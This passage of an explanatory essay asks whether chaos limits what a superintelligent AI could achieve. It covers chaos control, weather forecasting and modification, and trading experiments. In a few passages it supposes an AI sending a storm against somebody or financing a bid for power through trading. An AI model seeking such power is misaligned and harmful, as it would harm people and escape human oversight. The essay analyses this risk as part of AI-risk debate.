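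So the sensor must distinguish more than five values per bounce on average. That is more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Earlier researchers proved the general result, known as the data-rate theorem, which Kostina and Hassibi (2016) recount in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*. If each step multiplies the error by A, and disturbances have a known limit, a controller can keep the error bounded if and only if it receives more than log₂ A bits per step.

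The theorem lets us compare a forecaster with a controller. To predict the ball's path through 12 bounces, a forecaster needs about 28 bits of precision at the launch. For 1,000 bounces, it would need more than 2,300 bits, a precision that is physically impossible to measure. A controller that keeps the ball on course for 1,000 bounces needs at least as much information in total, but it can collect a little over 2 bits per bounce with an ordinary sensor, because microscopic errors have grown large enough to measure by the time they matter.

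Receiving just over 2.3 bits per bounce only stops the error from growing without limit, and keeping the error small takes a higher rate. Kostina and Hassibi show that the required rate rises without limit as the controller approaches the best possible performance. In one of their examples, raising the rate from about 1.4 to 4.3 bits per step greatly improves control, but raising it further brings virtually no improvement. The remaining error comes from new disturbances that the controller has not yet observed. The diminishing returns that Heninger and Johnson describe therefore appear in control as well, but at rates where the controller already works well.

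A larger problem is a sudden disturbance that pushes the system outside the sensor's range. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (Zamani and Yang, 2026) presents a controller for disturbances of unknown size. When the sensor loses the system, the controller stops pushing and widens its search at each step, faster than the error can grow, until it finds the system again. The paper proves that the controller will always find the system in a finite time if the disturbances are finite, and that the final error depends on the size of the later disturbances. The proof assumes that the same equation holds however far the system strays and that the controller can push as hard as necessary, and neither is true of a pinball that has already dropped between the flippers.

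### Controlling chaos in the laboratory

The pinball equation treats each bounce in isolation, but physicists have also controlled systems that are chaotic as a whole. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) starts from the fact that chaotic motion typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating paths. On Heninger's board, one such path runs straight back and forth between two discs. A ball placed exactly on this path would follow it forever, but the slightest error would soon carry the ball away.

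In their method, the experimenter first records the system for a while and picks out a repeating path with useful properties. The record shows how the system moves near that path, and how the path shifts when the experimenter changes a setting, such as a voltage. The method doesn't require equations of motion. The experimenter then waits until the system happens to come close to the path, and changes the setting slightly so that the next cycle brings it closer. After that, a small adjustment at each cycle keeps it near the path.

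Smaller adjustments mean longer waits, because the system has to come closer to the path before they can work. Random noise sometimes pushes the system off the path, and it then moves chaotically until it comes near again. Ott and colleagues tested these predictions on a computer model.

William Ditto and colleagues carried out the first physical test later in 1990. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) reports that Ditto's team used a thin metal ribbon, 10 centimetres long and fixed at its base, whose stiffness changed with the surrounding magnetic field. A field that oscillated a little less than once a second made the ribbon swing chaotically. The team mapped its behaviour from 2,350 measurements, covering about 46 minutes of motion. By adjusting the steady part of the field, they then held the ribbon on a single repeating swing for more than 200,000 cycles,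 or about 64 hours. The adjustments never exceeded 9 per cent, and the controller calculated each adjustment in about a thousandth of the time a swing took.

Chaos can even make control easier, because the sensitivity that makes long forecasts unreliable also lets a small, well-timed push have a large effect. A small adjustment to a system in a stable cycle changes its motion only slightly, but small adjustments to a chaotic system can, as Ott and colleagues point out, select any of a large number of different motions.

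But the method can select only motions the system already contains, and it relies on the system returning near the chosen path. Unlike the ribbon, which always returned, a pinball may not. The ribbon experiment also used a small, well-instrumented apparatus. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still regarded controlling patterns spread out in space, such as fluid turbulence, as an open problem.

### What correction requires

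AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that a system may be controllable even if nobody can predict it, and states two conditions for control. The controller must be able to supply a signal of the same kind as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must supply it faster than the errors grow. On Heninger's board, a player with a movable disc and a good camera could meet both conditions. If the discs are fixed, the player meets neither, and a superintelligent player would lose the ball just as a person would.

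The controller also has to keep measuring and correcting the system. In the pinball example, the error is at most half a millimetre while the corrections continue. If they stop, the error can exceed the radius of a disc after three more bounces. To make a chaotic system behave in a certain way for a year, an agent would need working sensors and some means of acting on the system throughout. Anyone who could block either for a few error-growth periods could make the agent lose control.

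A second agent can also make corrections and push the ball the other way. Neither the pinball equation nor the ribbon experiment includes an opponent. Branwen's reply therefore shows that a chaotic system can be controlled, but not whether an AI would have the sensors, means and freedom from interference that control requires.

### Does the chaos argument prove too much?

In its simplest form, the chaos argument is that plans need predictions, chaos makes predictions fail, and chaos is common, so a superintelligence could not achieve much by planning. Critics object that the same reasoning applies to human planners. If it were sound, people could not achieve much by planning either, but they have built cities and travelled to the moon.

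A defender can answer that people have succeeded by exploiting the predictable parts of the world, and that few such parts are left for a machine to find. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it is a new claim that chaos theory does not support. If it were true, human science and engineering should also be close to their limits. Pinball players get around chaos by catching the ball, and the defender would also have to show that a machine could find no way around the chaos that remains.

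This objection does not refute Heninger and Johnson's position, because they claim only that chaos severely limits performance on some tasks, and they expect ample room for improvement on many others. AI Impacts says an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. It also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that extra cognitive skill helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, so people with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this conclusion unlikely. It thinks their argument suggests that the gap in skill may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

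A small advantage could still decide a contest. An AI could beat the best human pinball player by dropping the ball less often, even if it could not predict the thirteenth bounce. It also would not get tired. How much this advantage matters in other tasks depends on whether the agent can keep correcting, as in pinball with flippers, or acts once and cannot correct the result, as on Heninger's board.

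## Weather: better forecasts and little influence on storms

People can forecast a hurricane's path several days ahead but can't change it. Both sides of the debate about AI risk therefore use the weather as an example.

Sceptics use the weather to show that foresight has a limit. According to an article in The Conversation, an AI could not outsmart people by planning around very accurate long-range forecasts, because the atmosphere makes them impossible. A reader of Understanding AI writes that no AI will ever predict the weather much further ahead than people do now. Sceptics can add that even a perfect forecast of a storm gives nobody power over it.

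Their opponents point out that people benefit from forecasts without controlling the weather. Farmers bring in the harvest before rain, airlines fly around storms, and coastal towns evacuate. Another reader of Understanding AI replies that an AI whose foresight was far from perfect could still be dangerous if it predicted much better than people do.

The Conversation's article also considers whether the universe only looks random because human minds are too limited to find rules that a greater intelligence could. Knowing those rules would not make long-range weather forecasts reliable, because a forecaster would still need an almost exact measurement of current conditions.

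### How far ahead forecasts work

Meteorologists often measure forecast skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from the seasonal average across a whole map with the departures that occurred. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no useful detail scores about 0. By convention, a forecast counts as useful as long as it scores at least 0.6.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two kinds of forecasting system. The older one calculates the motion of the air from the laws of physics. The newer one, which became fully operational in 2025, is a machine-learning model trained on decades of past weather. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the newer system's errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller in forecasts of up to about two weeks.

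The gain looks smaller when measured in time. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) put the machine-learning models' lead at about a third of a day for large-scale atmospheric flow. A six-day machine-learning forecast is therefore about as good as a forecast of five days and 16 hours from the old system. For rain, the gain is between half a day and a full day.

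The physics-based system's three-day forecasts now misplace the centre of a tropical cyclone by slightly under 150 kilometres on average, its best result so far. The machine-learning system predicts cyclones' positions more accurately but tends to underestimate their strength.

ECMWF's physics-based forecasts are improving in week two but hardly at all in weeks three and four. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, note that meteorologists call the period from two weeks to two months ahead a "predictability desert". Their model leaves out fine detail and predicts only slow changes in the atmosphere. It does about as well as ECMWF's physics-based forecasts overall, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. Such a forecast can show that a month will be wetter than usual, but not which day it will rain.

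Running a weather model for longer doesn't let it forecast correctly further ahead, even if the weather it produces is realistic. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine machine-learning models through two simulated years. One began producing impossible values after eight or nine days. Another, Aurora, produced realistic weather for the whole two years, even when its starting point was a picture of a cat.

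The traditional limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts dates to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Researchers estimated in 2019 that measuring the current atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

Greater precision extends weather forecasts so little because errors in small features, such as thunderstorms, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. In pinball, each equal improvement in precision extends the prediction by the same number of bounces, but in the atmosphere each improvement may add less time than the one before. If the first added four days, the second two, the third one, and so on, halving each time, the total gain would never exceed eight days.

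### Tests beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind. A forecast normally starts from the best available estimate of the current weather. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from such an estimate, compared it with the weather that followed, and changed the estimate slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each starting date, fitting the forecast to two days of weather at first and eventually to 14 or 32 days.

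Across 732 starting times in 2020, the changes reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In the 61 cases tuned over 32 days, forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and had detectable skill until day 33. The tuned forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at five.

The method depends on knowing what the weather did next, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find the better starting points in real time. They did show that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from a suitable starting point.

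This is hard because two starting states, six hours apart, had to reproduce 128 later states, so the researchers could adjust only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as they were trying to match. The forecasts tuned on 14 days of weather also stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, although the tuning used nothing after day 14. But a forecast that is nearly right on day 14 is in effect a new forecast starting that day, and even under the traditional limit it could stay useful for roughly two more weeks.

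The changes might also have compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than corrected mistakes about the weather. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting points to Huawei's Pangu-Weather model. At four days, the error fell by 62 per cent in GraphCast but only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting point alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. A better fit therefore isn't enough to tell whether the starting point or the model was wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting point only if it improved the forecasts of both models, which narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. This method may find real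 errors in the starting point, but it also depends on hindsight.

Machine-learning models may also be easier to predict than the atmosphere. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors grow explosively in physics-based models but not in machine-learning ones. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time has more realistic error growth, but its forecasts are useful for only two days.

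Vonich and Hakim favor another interpretation: small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly, and the real atmosphere is predictable for at least a month. A series of successful forecasts made a month ahead would be much stronger evidence for this than a fit to past weather. Even if they are right, a superintelligence would gain only about two weeks of detailed foresight.

### Attempts to change the weather

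The best-known attempt to weaken hurricanes was Project Stormfury, which the United States government ran from 1962 to 1983. According to NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, the plan was for aircraft to drop silver iodide into the clouds outside the eyewall, the ring of violent storms around a hurricane's eye. The silver iodide would make very cold liquid water freeze, releasing heat that would strengthen the outer clouds until they formed a new, wider eyewall.

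The winds should then slow down, as a spinning skater does when they stretch out their arms. If the air kept all its angular momentum, winds in a ring 25 per cent wider would be 20 per cent slower.

The most encouraging test was on Hurricane Debbie in August 1969. Weather Modification History reports that aircraft seeded the storm five times in eight hours on 18 August and did the same on 20 August. The strongest winds fell by about 30 per cent on the first day and by roughly half as much on the second.

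But Stormfury had no comparison group, and hurricanes often weaken and form new outer eyewalls without seeding. FOX6's *Change the weather?* counts only four seeded hurricanes and eight flights in the project, far too few to separate the effect of seeding from ordinary variation. The National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* concludes that the results were almost indistinguishable from natural changes.

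The physical theory also failed. *Project Stormfury* (1978), a review of the experiments, already cited radar evidence that mature hurricanes did not have the structure the plan was based on. Measurements from later flights showed that these storms contain plenty of natural ice and very little of the cold liquid water that silver iodide is supposed to freeze.

A randomised trial can separate the effect of cloud seeding from natural variation. In Wyoming, researchers chose two mountain ranges and waited until the clouds over both were suitable for seeding. They then randomly chose one range to seed with silver iodide from generators on the ground and left the other unseeded as a comparison. Roy Rasmussen and colleagues published the results in 2018.

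Over six years, the trial produced 118 usable cases and showed no clear effect. The p-value was 0.28, which means that if seeding did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 28 per cent of the time. Computer simulations of the same storms, with and without seeding, suggested that seeding added about 5 per cent to their snowfall. Only about 30 per cent of the yearly precipitation came from suitable clouds, so if the simulations are right, the gain over a year would be about 1.5 per cent.

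Cloud seeding can affect some clouds. In Idaho in January 2017, Jeffrey French and colleagues released silver iodide along a zigzag flight path, and radar then showed zigzag bands of snow downwind. But the aircraft had to find a suitable cloud first. AI Impacts calls the weather "partially controllable" by methods such as cloud seeding, provided that people adjust their actions daily. The trials support the weaker claim that seeding can modestly influence snowfall from clouds that were already close to producing it.

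### Small pushes and large storms

People can't overpower a hurricane. Chris Landsea, a NOAA meteorologist, calculated the energy released by an average hurricane, which drops 1.5 centimetres of rain a day over a circle 665 kilometres in radius. As water vapour condenses into this rain, it releases heat at about 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 170 times the world's average rate of electricity generation (about 3.5 × 10¹² watts). Only a small part of the heat drives the wind, but even that takes about 1.5 × 10¹² watts, a little under half of the world's electricity.

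Anyone who wants to control a hurricane therefore has to hope that a small push at the right moment will grow. A saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann expresses this hope, claiming that people will predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The physicist Freeman Dyson gives the saying in *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), recalling a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton in about 1950, so the wording rests on a memory almost four decades old. But von Neumann certainly took the general idea seriously. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he discussed changing the climate by spreading dark material over ice so that it would absorb more sunlight.

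Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong, because chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. The experiment with the metal ribbon shows that Dyson's claim was too sweeping, but it does not show that von Neumann was right about the weather.

In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested the idea on a very simple model devised by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. The model has three variables and traces a path shaped like a butterfly's two wings, moving between them at irregular times. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) explains that Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep the model on one wing.

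Miyoshi and Sun let one run of the model stand for nature. The controller received only imperfect measurements of this run and used them to make several slightly different forecasts. If some forecasts crossed to the other wing and others did not, the controller compared them and gave the run a small push in the direction of those that stayed. When the forecasts extended far enough ahead, pushes smaller than 3 per cent of the measurement error kept the run on the chosen wing.

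Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard extended the method in 2023 to a model with 40 variables arranged in a circle, and used it to reduce the number of extreme events over 100 simulated years. Other researchers have since used more realistic simulations. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) applies a related method to a simulated tropical cyclone. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) compares methods for reducing simulated rainfall, but some of the larger interventions broke the model's physical consistency and made the simulation fail. A Japanese research programme aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

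Small pushes work in Lorenz's model because the controller has the exact equations, can measure all three variables, and can push any of them in any direction. Nobody has these advantages in the atmosphere. The researchers can also rerun the simulation without the push to see what difference it made. If someone pushed a real hurricane and it turned away from the coast, they would have trouble telling whether the push caused the turn, as the Stormfury crews did with their own results, because hurricanes often turn by themselves.

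Changing the temperature of the air even slightly can also take a great deal of energy. Warming a layer of air 1,000 kilometres long, 1,000 kilometres wide and one kilometre deep by a tenth of a degree takes about 10¹⁷ joules, roughly as much energy as the electricity the world uses in eight hours.

An earlier push could be smaller because it would have longer to grow, but the controller would need a longer forecast to know which way to push. Suppose that disturbances double every day, as they eventually do in GraphCast, and that detailed forecasts are reliable for ten days. A push could grow about a thousandfold in that time, so to change that layer of air by one degree, the controller would have to start with a change of about a thousandth of a degree. That would still take about 10¹⁵ joules, the output of a large power station over 12 days, delivered in the right pattern across a million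 square kilometres.

This estimate is rough, and a cleverer controller might find places where less energy would be enough. Physics does not rule out steering a storm, but nobody has shown that it works outside computer simulations, and a superintelligence would need equipment that does not exist.

### The umbrella and the rain dance

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors explain in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) why a forecast is enough for some decisions but not others. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. By contrast, a person facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

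Let x be the decision, y the weather and π(x, y) the payoff. A small change in the decision then changes the payoff by

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dx)

The first term is the direct effect of the decision, given the weather, and the second is its effect through a change in the weather. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so dy/dx is zero and only the first term remains. Its size depends on whether it rains, which a passive forecast can predict. A rain dance can only help through the second term, and a passive forecast gives no information about dy/dx.

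Suppose getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella. Carrying one is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. The same forecast can't settle whether to pay for a rain dance, because that depends on whether dancing brings rain. Past records could mislead on this point, because people dance during droughts, which could make dancing seem to cause dry weather. The Wyoming researchers chose at random which mountain range to seed to avoid this kind of error.

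Taking an umbrella also relies on some knowledge of cause and effect, but people already know that umbrellas keep them dry. They also already know enough about cause and effect to make many other useful decisions. For example, a cyclone will arrive whether or not a town evacuates, and people know that a strong shelter on high ground is safer than a hut on the beach.

In Bangladesh, such decisions have saved many lives without weakening the storms. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. Before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the government moved more than two million people to shelters, and the storm killed a few dozen in the country. The storms differed, and Bangladesh had also built embankments and thousands of shelters since 1970, so forecasting does not account for the whole drop in deaths.

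Sceptics point out that nobody controls storms, while their opponents are thinking of how people use forecasts to prepare for them. An AI that predicted the weather better could protect its own equipment or choose a good day for an operation. To send a storm against somebody, it would also need to know how to cause one and have the means to do so.

### When a long-range forecast is worth less

Even for decisions like whether to carry an umbrella, being unable to forecast far ahead matters less to someone who can keep changing their plans. *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) models a decision-maker who tries to keep up with a changing environment, where every adjustment has a cost. In this model, short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

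A simple example shows why. Suppose the manager of a reservoir wants to keep the water level X close to an ideal level θ, which changes with the weather. Each day the manager pays a penalty for being away from the ideal and another for changing the level:

(X(t) − θ(t))² + α(X(t) − X(t−1))²

A larger α makes adjustment more expensive. The manager's best plan is to move part of the way from yesterday's level towards a weighted average of the ideal levels expected from today onwards. A forecast for k days ahead counts aᵏ times as much as today's ideal level, where a is between 0 and 1 and rises with α.

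| Cost of adjustment (α) | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 73% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% |

If adjusting is cheap, the manager can practically ignore the forecast for ten days ahead and wait for a better one, but if it is expensive, the manager has to start adjusting early and the distant forecast becomes important.

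This weakens the sceptical argument based on the two-week limit on forecasts, because an AI that could react quickly would lose little by not seeing further ahead. It also weakens the claim that superhuman long-range foresight would be a great advantage, since people who can react quickly would not need it either. Long-range knowledge matters most for decisions that are hard to undo, such as where to put a building.

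### The Texas floods of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, most of them in Kerr County on the Guadalupe River. The dead included 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls. At nearby Hunt, the river rose about 26 feet (8 metres) in 45 minutes.

The National Weather Service issued a flood watch for the region early in the afternoon of 3 July. At 1.14 a.m. on 4 July it issued a flash flood warning for part of Kerr County, which set off alerts on mobile phones. At 4.03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious level.

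The flood watch forecast up to 7 inches of rain in isolated places, but some places had more than 10. It also covered a large area, and officials can't evacuate several counties every time a flood is possible. With an exact forecast on the afternoon of 3 July, they might have evacuated the riverside camps in daylight.

But the warning at 1.14 a.m. left many people time to walk to higher ground. Most were asleep, and mobile reception along the river was patchy. Kerr County had looked into a flood warning system with sirens years earlier but had failed to get the money. At 4.22 a.m. a firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to send a mass phone alert, and they replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received the alert about an hour later, and others much later. The county's emergency coordinator afterwards told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep.

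The main failure was therefore in getting the warning to the people who needed to move. In Comfort, a town further downstream, sirens sounded and nobody died, although the town also had more time before the water arrived. A much better forecaster limited to the same warning channels would still have faced sleeping residents and missing sirens. Being able to sound sirens along the river could have saved many people, even with the existing forecast.

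Some of the deaths were avoidable without a forecast of this storm. Several cabins at Camp Mystic stood on land that federal maps had marked as likely to flood. The owners could have moved them years earlier, knowing only that the river would flood one day.

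## Financial markets: traders who are shown tomorrow's news

The reader of Understanding AI who doubts that AI will greatly extend weather forecasts has the same doubt about stock market forecasts. But markets should be one of the easiest places to turn foresight into results. Nobody knows how to divert a hurricane, whereas anyone with a brokerage account can trade on a forecast of share prices within seconds and earn money if it is right.

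The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb conjectured that an investor who received the news a day early would go bust in less than a year.

### The crystal ball experiment

In November 2023, Haghani, White and Bell's investment firm, Elm Wealth, tested this idea on 118 young adults with financial training, most of them graduate students in finance or business at four selective American universities. Each player received $50, had 45 minutes to trade with it, and kept the final balance, up to $100. They describe the test in *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024).

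The game covered 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. For each day, players saw a front page of the Wall Street Journal in advance, with the market prices blacked out. They could bet on a rise or a fall in the S&P 500 share index, 30-year US government bonds, or both, or they could skip the day. For example, players who saw Wednesday's paper traded at Monday's closing prices, and their trades closed at Tuesday's.

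The rules let players bet with borrowed money (leverage). At the maximum leverage of 50 times, a player with $50 could hold $2,500 of shares, and a 2 per cent fall in the share price would wipe out the $50.

The players finished with an average of $51.62, a gain of 3.2 per cent that could easily have been luck. About 45 per cent lost money and 16 per cent went bust, while 20 per cent reached the $100 limit. Players got the direction right in only 51.5 per cent of their 2,067 trades. They did better with bonds (56.2 per cent) than with shares (48.2 per cent), but they made 40 per cent more trades in shares.

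They also did not bet more on the days when they were more often right. They used leverage of more than 20 times on about 30 per cent of the days they traded. On 17 occasions, players used the maximum leverage in both markets at once, which gave them nearly a 50 per cent chance of losing everything in a day.

Elm Wealth then invited five senior traders from banks and hedge funds to play. All five made money, with an average gain of 130 per cent and a median gain of 60 per cent. They got the direction right about 63 per cent of the time, skipped about a third of the possible trades, and bet heavily on a few.

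This comparison has weaknesses. Elm Wealth chose the five for their success, and nobody supervised their play. Their results ranged from 1.2 to 5.6 times their starting money. The students played for small sums and could not lose more than their $50, so some may have gambled more than they would with their own savings.

### Foreseeing the news and foreseeing the price

The front page described events but not how prices had responded, so players also had to forecast the response, which is often difficult. A strong employment report can raise share prices because the economy is growing, or lower them because investors expect higher interest rates.

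About 1,500 other people played the game for fun on Elm Wealth's website, and the median player lost about 30 per cent. But six of them replayed it until they knew every price movement, which made choosing what to do trivial. They bet the maximum on each movement and multiplied their starting wealth by 70,575.

Seeing news early may help a trader more when it concerns a single company than when it comes from a general front page. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after a headline reports better results than expected, and bets on a fall after a disappointment. Matching headlines to prices by date alone accidentally gives such a rule future information, because it trades at the 4 p.m. close on news that came out later that evening. With this mistake, 178 late headlines earned 1.03 per cent per trade. When the rule traded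 at the next opening after publication, the same headlines lost 0.08 per cent per trade.

Elm Wealth describes a similar case with real money, in which traders bought unpublished company announcements from hackers who had broken into three newswires. The traders often misjudged how the market would react, but they made a decent return until American regulators caught them.

The students' poor results are therefore partly a failure of forecasting, because even though they knew the news in advance, they could predict very little about the prices they were betting on.

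### How much to bet

Elm Wealth also blames the size of the students' bets. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r dollars for each dollar staked, the best share is

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

At even odds, r is 1 and the formula becomes f = 2p − 1. A gambler with a 60 per cent chance of winning should therefore stake 20 per cent of their wealth.

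Larger stakes are dangerous because gains and losses multiply. A gambler who stakes 60 per cent has 1.6 times as much money after a win and 0.4 times as much after a loss. One win and one loss, in either order, leave 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 of the original sum. Over many even-odds bets, the typical growth per bet is

g = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The table shows what happens to $100 after 100 bets if the gambler wins 60 of them.

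| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet | $100 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 60% | −8.1% | 2 cents |

All four gamblers make the same forecasts and differ only in the size of their bets. Staking 60 per cent raises the average wealth of a large group of gamblers by 12 per cent per bet, but nearly all of that wealth goes to a few people with extraordinary winning streaks.

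Elm Wealth had already tested people on nearly the same problem in 2016. Players started with $25 and bet on a simulated coin that they knew had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Nearly 30 per cent of the players went bust. This is stronger evidence of a gap between foreseeing and acting than the newspaper experiment, because the players knew the exact odds and only had to decide how much to bet.

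In most real bets, gamblers have to estimate the odds, and overconfidence then leads them to stake too much. Someone who wins 60 per cent of the time but expects to win 80 per cent will follow Kelly's formula and stake 60 per cent, which shrinks their money by 8 per cent per bet. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a general form of this result:

g = D(truth, market) − D(truth, gambler)

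Here D measures how far the gambler's probabilities, or those implied by the market's odds, are from the true ones. A gambler's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the true ones than the market's are. For the overconfident gambler, the market's error adds 0.020 per bet to growth, but the gambler's own error subtracts 0.105.

Bill Benter, who used a computer model to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, protected himself against such errors by staking only a fraction of what the Kelly formula recommended. In the table, staking half the Kelly amount still gives about three quarters of the growth.

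Elm Wealth attributes the five traders' success mostly to better bet sizing, although they also forecast better than the students. A simplified game of 20 even-odds bets shows how the two skills combine. Each figure is what a player starting with $100 would typically have at the end.

| Correct forecasts | Kelly stake | 60% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 51.5%, like the students | $101 | $2 |
| 63%, like the traders | $198 | $42 |

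Poor bet sizing explains the students' bankruptcies better than their low profits. A player who forecasts no better than the students gains almost nothing from perfect bet sizing, although one who forecasts as well as the traders still loses more than half their money by staking too much. Elm Wealth calculated a slightly larger benefit from bet sizing in the real game, where sensible, constant leverage would have raised the students' average gain from 3.2 to 10 per cent and none would have gone bust.

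A sceptic about AI risk can fairly say that the students had relevant training and saw the news in advance, yet gained almost nothing. Someone worried about the risk can reply that the traders saw the same front pages and more than doubled their money on average. They had learned which news moves prices and how much to stake, and a superintelligence could presumably learn both more thoroughly. The two readings are compatible, since advance news is not enough by itself but the traders' results suggest that people can acquire much of what is missing through practice.

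The experiment doesn't show by how much a better player could outperform the five traders. It also left out two difficulties that become serious with larger sums. Trades in the game didn't affect the price, and no player was forced out of a position before the day's close.

### Orders that move the price

A large buyer soon uses up the cheapest offers and has to pay more for the rest. Traders call this price impact. Wang's benchmark estimates the extra cost as

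σ√(Q/V)

where σ is how much the share price typically varies in a day, Q is the size of the order and V is the value of the shares that change hands on an average day.

Suppose a share's price varies by 2 per cent a day, investors trade $1 billion of it daily, and one trader knows for certain that it will rise by 1 per cent. If we ignore the cost of selling again, the trader's profit is

Q(0.01 − 0.02√(Q/V))

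The most profitable order is about $111 million, which earns about $370,000. An order of $250 million would earn nothing, because the trader would push the price up by the full 1 per cent while buying. Another $10 billion to invest would not increase the profit on this share.

A better forecast would increase the profit. If the trader knew that a share would rise by 2 per cent, the best order would be about $444 million and the profit about $3 million, eight times as much. The formula is less reliable for orders this large, and Wang's benchmark caps orders at 1 per cent of a day's trading. But the example shows that better foresight can greatly increase a trader's profit even when the market limits how much one trader can earn from it.

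The six players who multiplied their money by 70,575 faced no such limit. At that rate, $1 million would become more than $70 billion. A real trader could not place bets of up to 50 times that sum without moving the price. Benter also limited his stakes because his own bets worsened the odds. A trader can spread money over many markets, but large, regular purchases may attract imitators, who push prices up further.

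Price impact is also an example of power without control, because a large trader can easily move a price, but usually in the direction that makes the trade less profitable. An AI that wanted to finance a bid for power by trading would face these limits, although the largest hedge funds still earn billions within them.

### A correct trader who runs out of money

A trader can also be right about where a price will end up and go bust before it gets there. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analysed this problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a very close substitute, where it is expensive.

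In their model, specialist traders find such price gaps but use other people's money to exploit them. The investors who supply the money can't evaluate the trades themselves, so they judge the traders by recent results. If a gap widens before it closes, the traders lose money and their investors withdraw funds. The traders then have the least money when the opportunity is greatest. Careful traders expect this and make smaller bets, which allows price gaps to last.

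Borrowing makes the problem worse. Suppose a bond costs $90 today and will certainly be worth $100 in two years. A trader who buys it without borrowing can wait, whatever happens to the price in between. A trader who borrows $81 of the purchase price loses all their own money if the bond falls to $81, and the lender may sell the bond long before it reaches $100.

Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, ran into this problem in 1998. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before, and Victor Haghani, who later helped run the crystal ball experiment.

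One of the fund's bets involved Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that shared the profits of a single oil business in fixed proportions. In the summer of 1997, Royal Dutch shares cost 8 to 10 per cent more than those proportions justified. The fund bet $2.3 billion that the difference would disappear, buying Shell shares and short-selling Royal Dutch. By the autumn of 1998, the difference had grown to about 22 per cent, and the fund had to close the position at a loss. The difference did later disappear, and the companies merged fully in 2005.

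The fund had started 1998 with about $4.7 billion of its own money and more than $120 billion of debt, so a fall of about 4 per cent in the value of its holdings would wipe it out. It was betting that certain price gaps would narrow, but when Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed into the safest assets and many of those gaps widened together.

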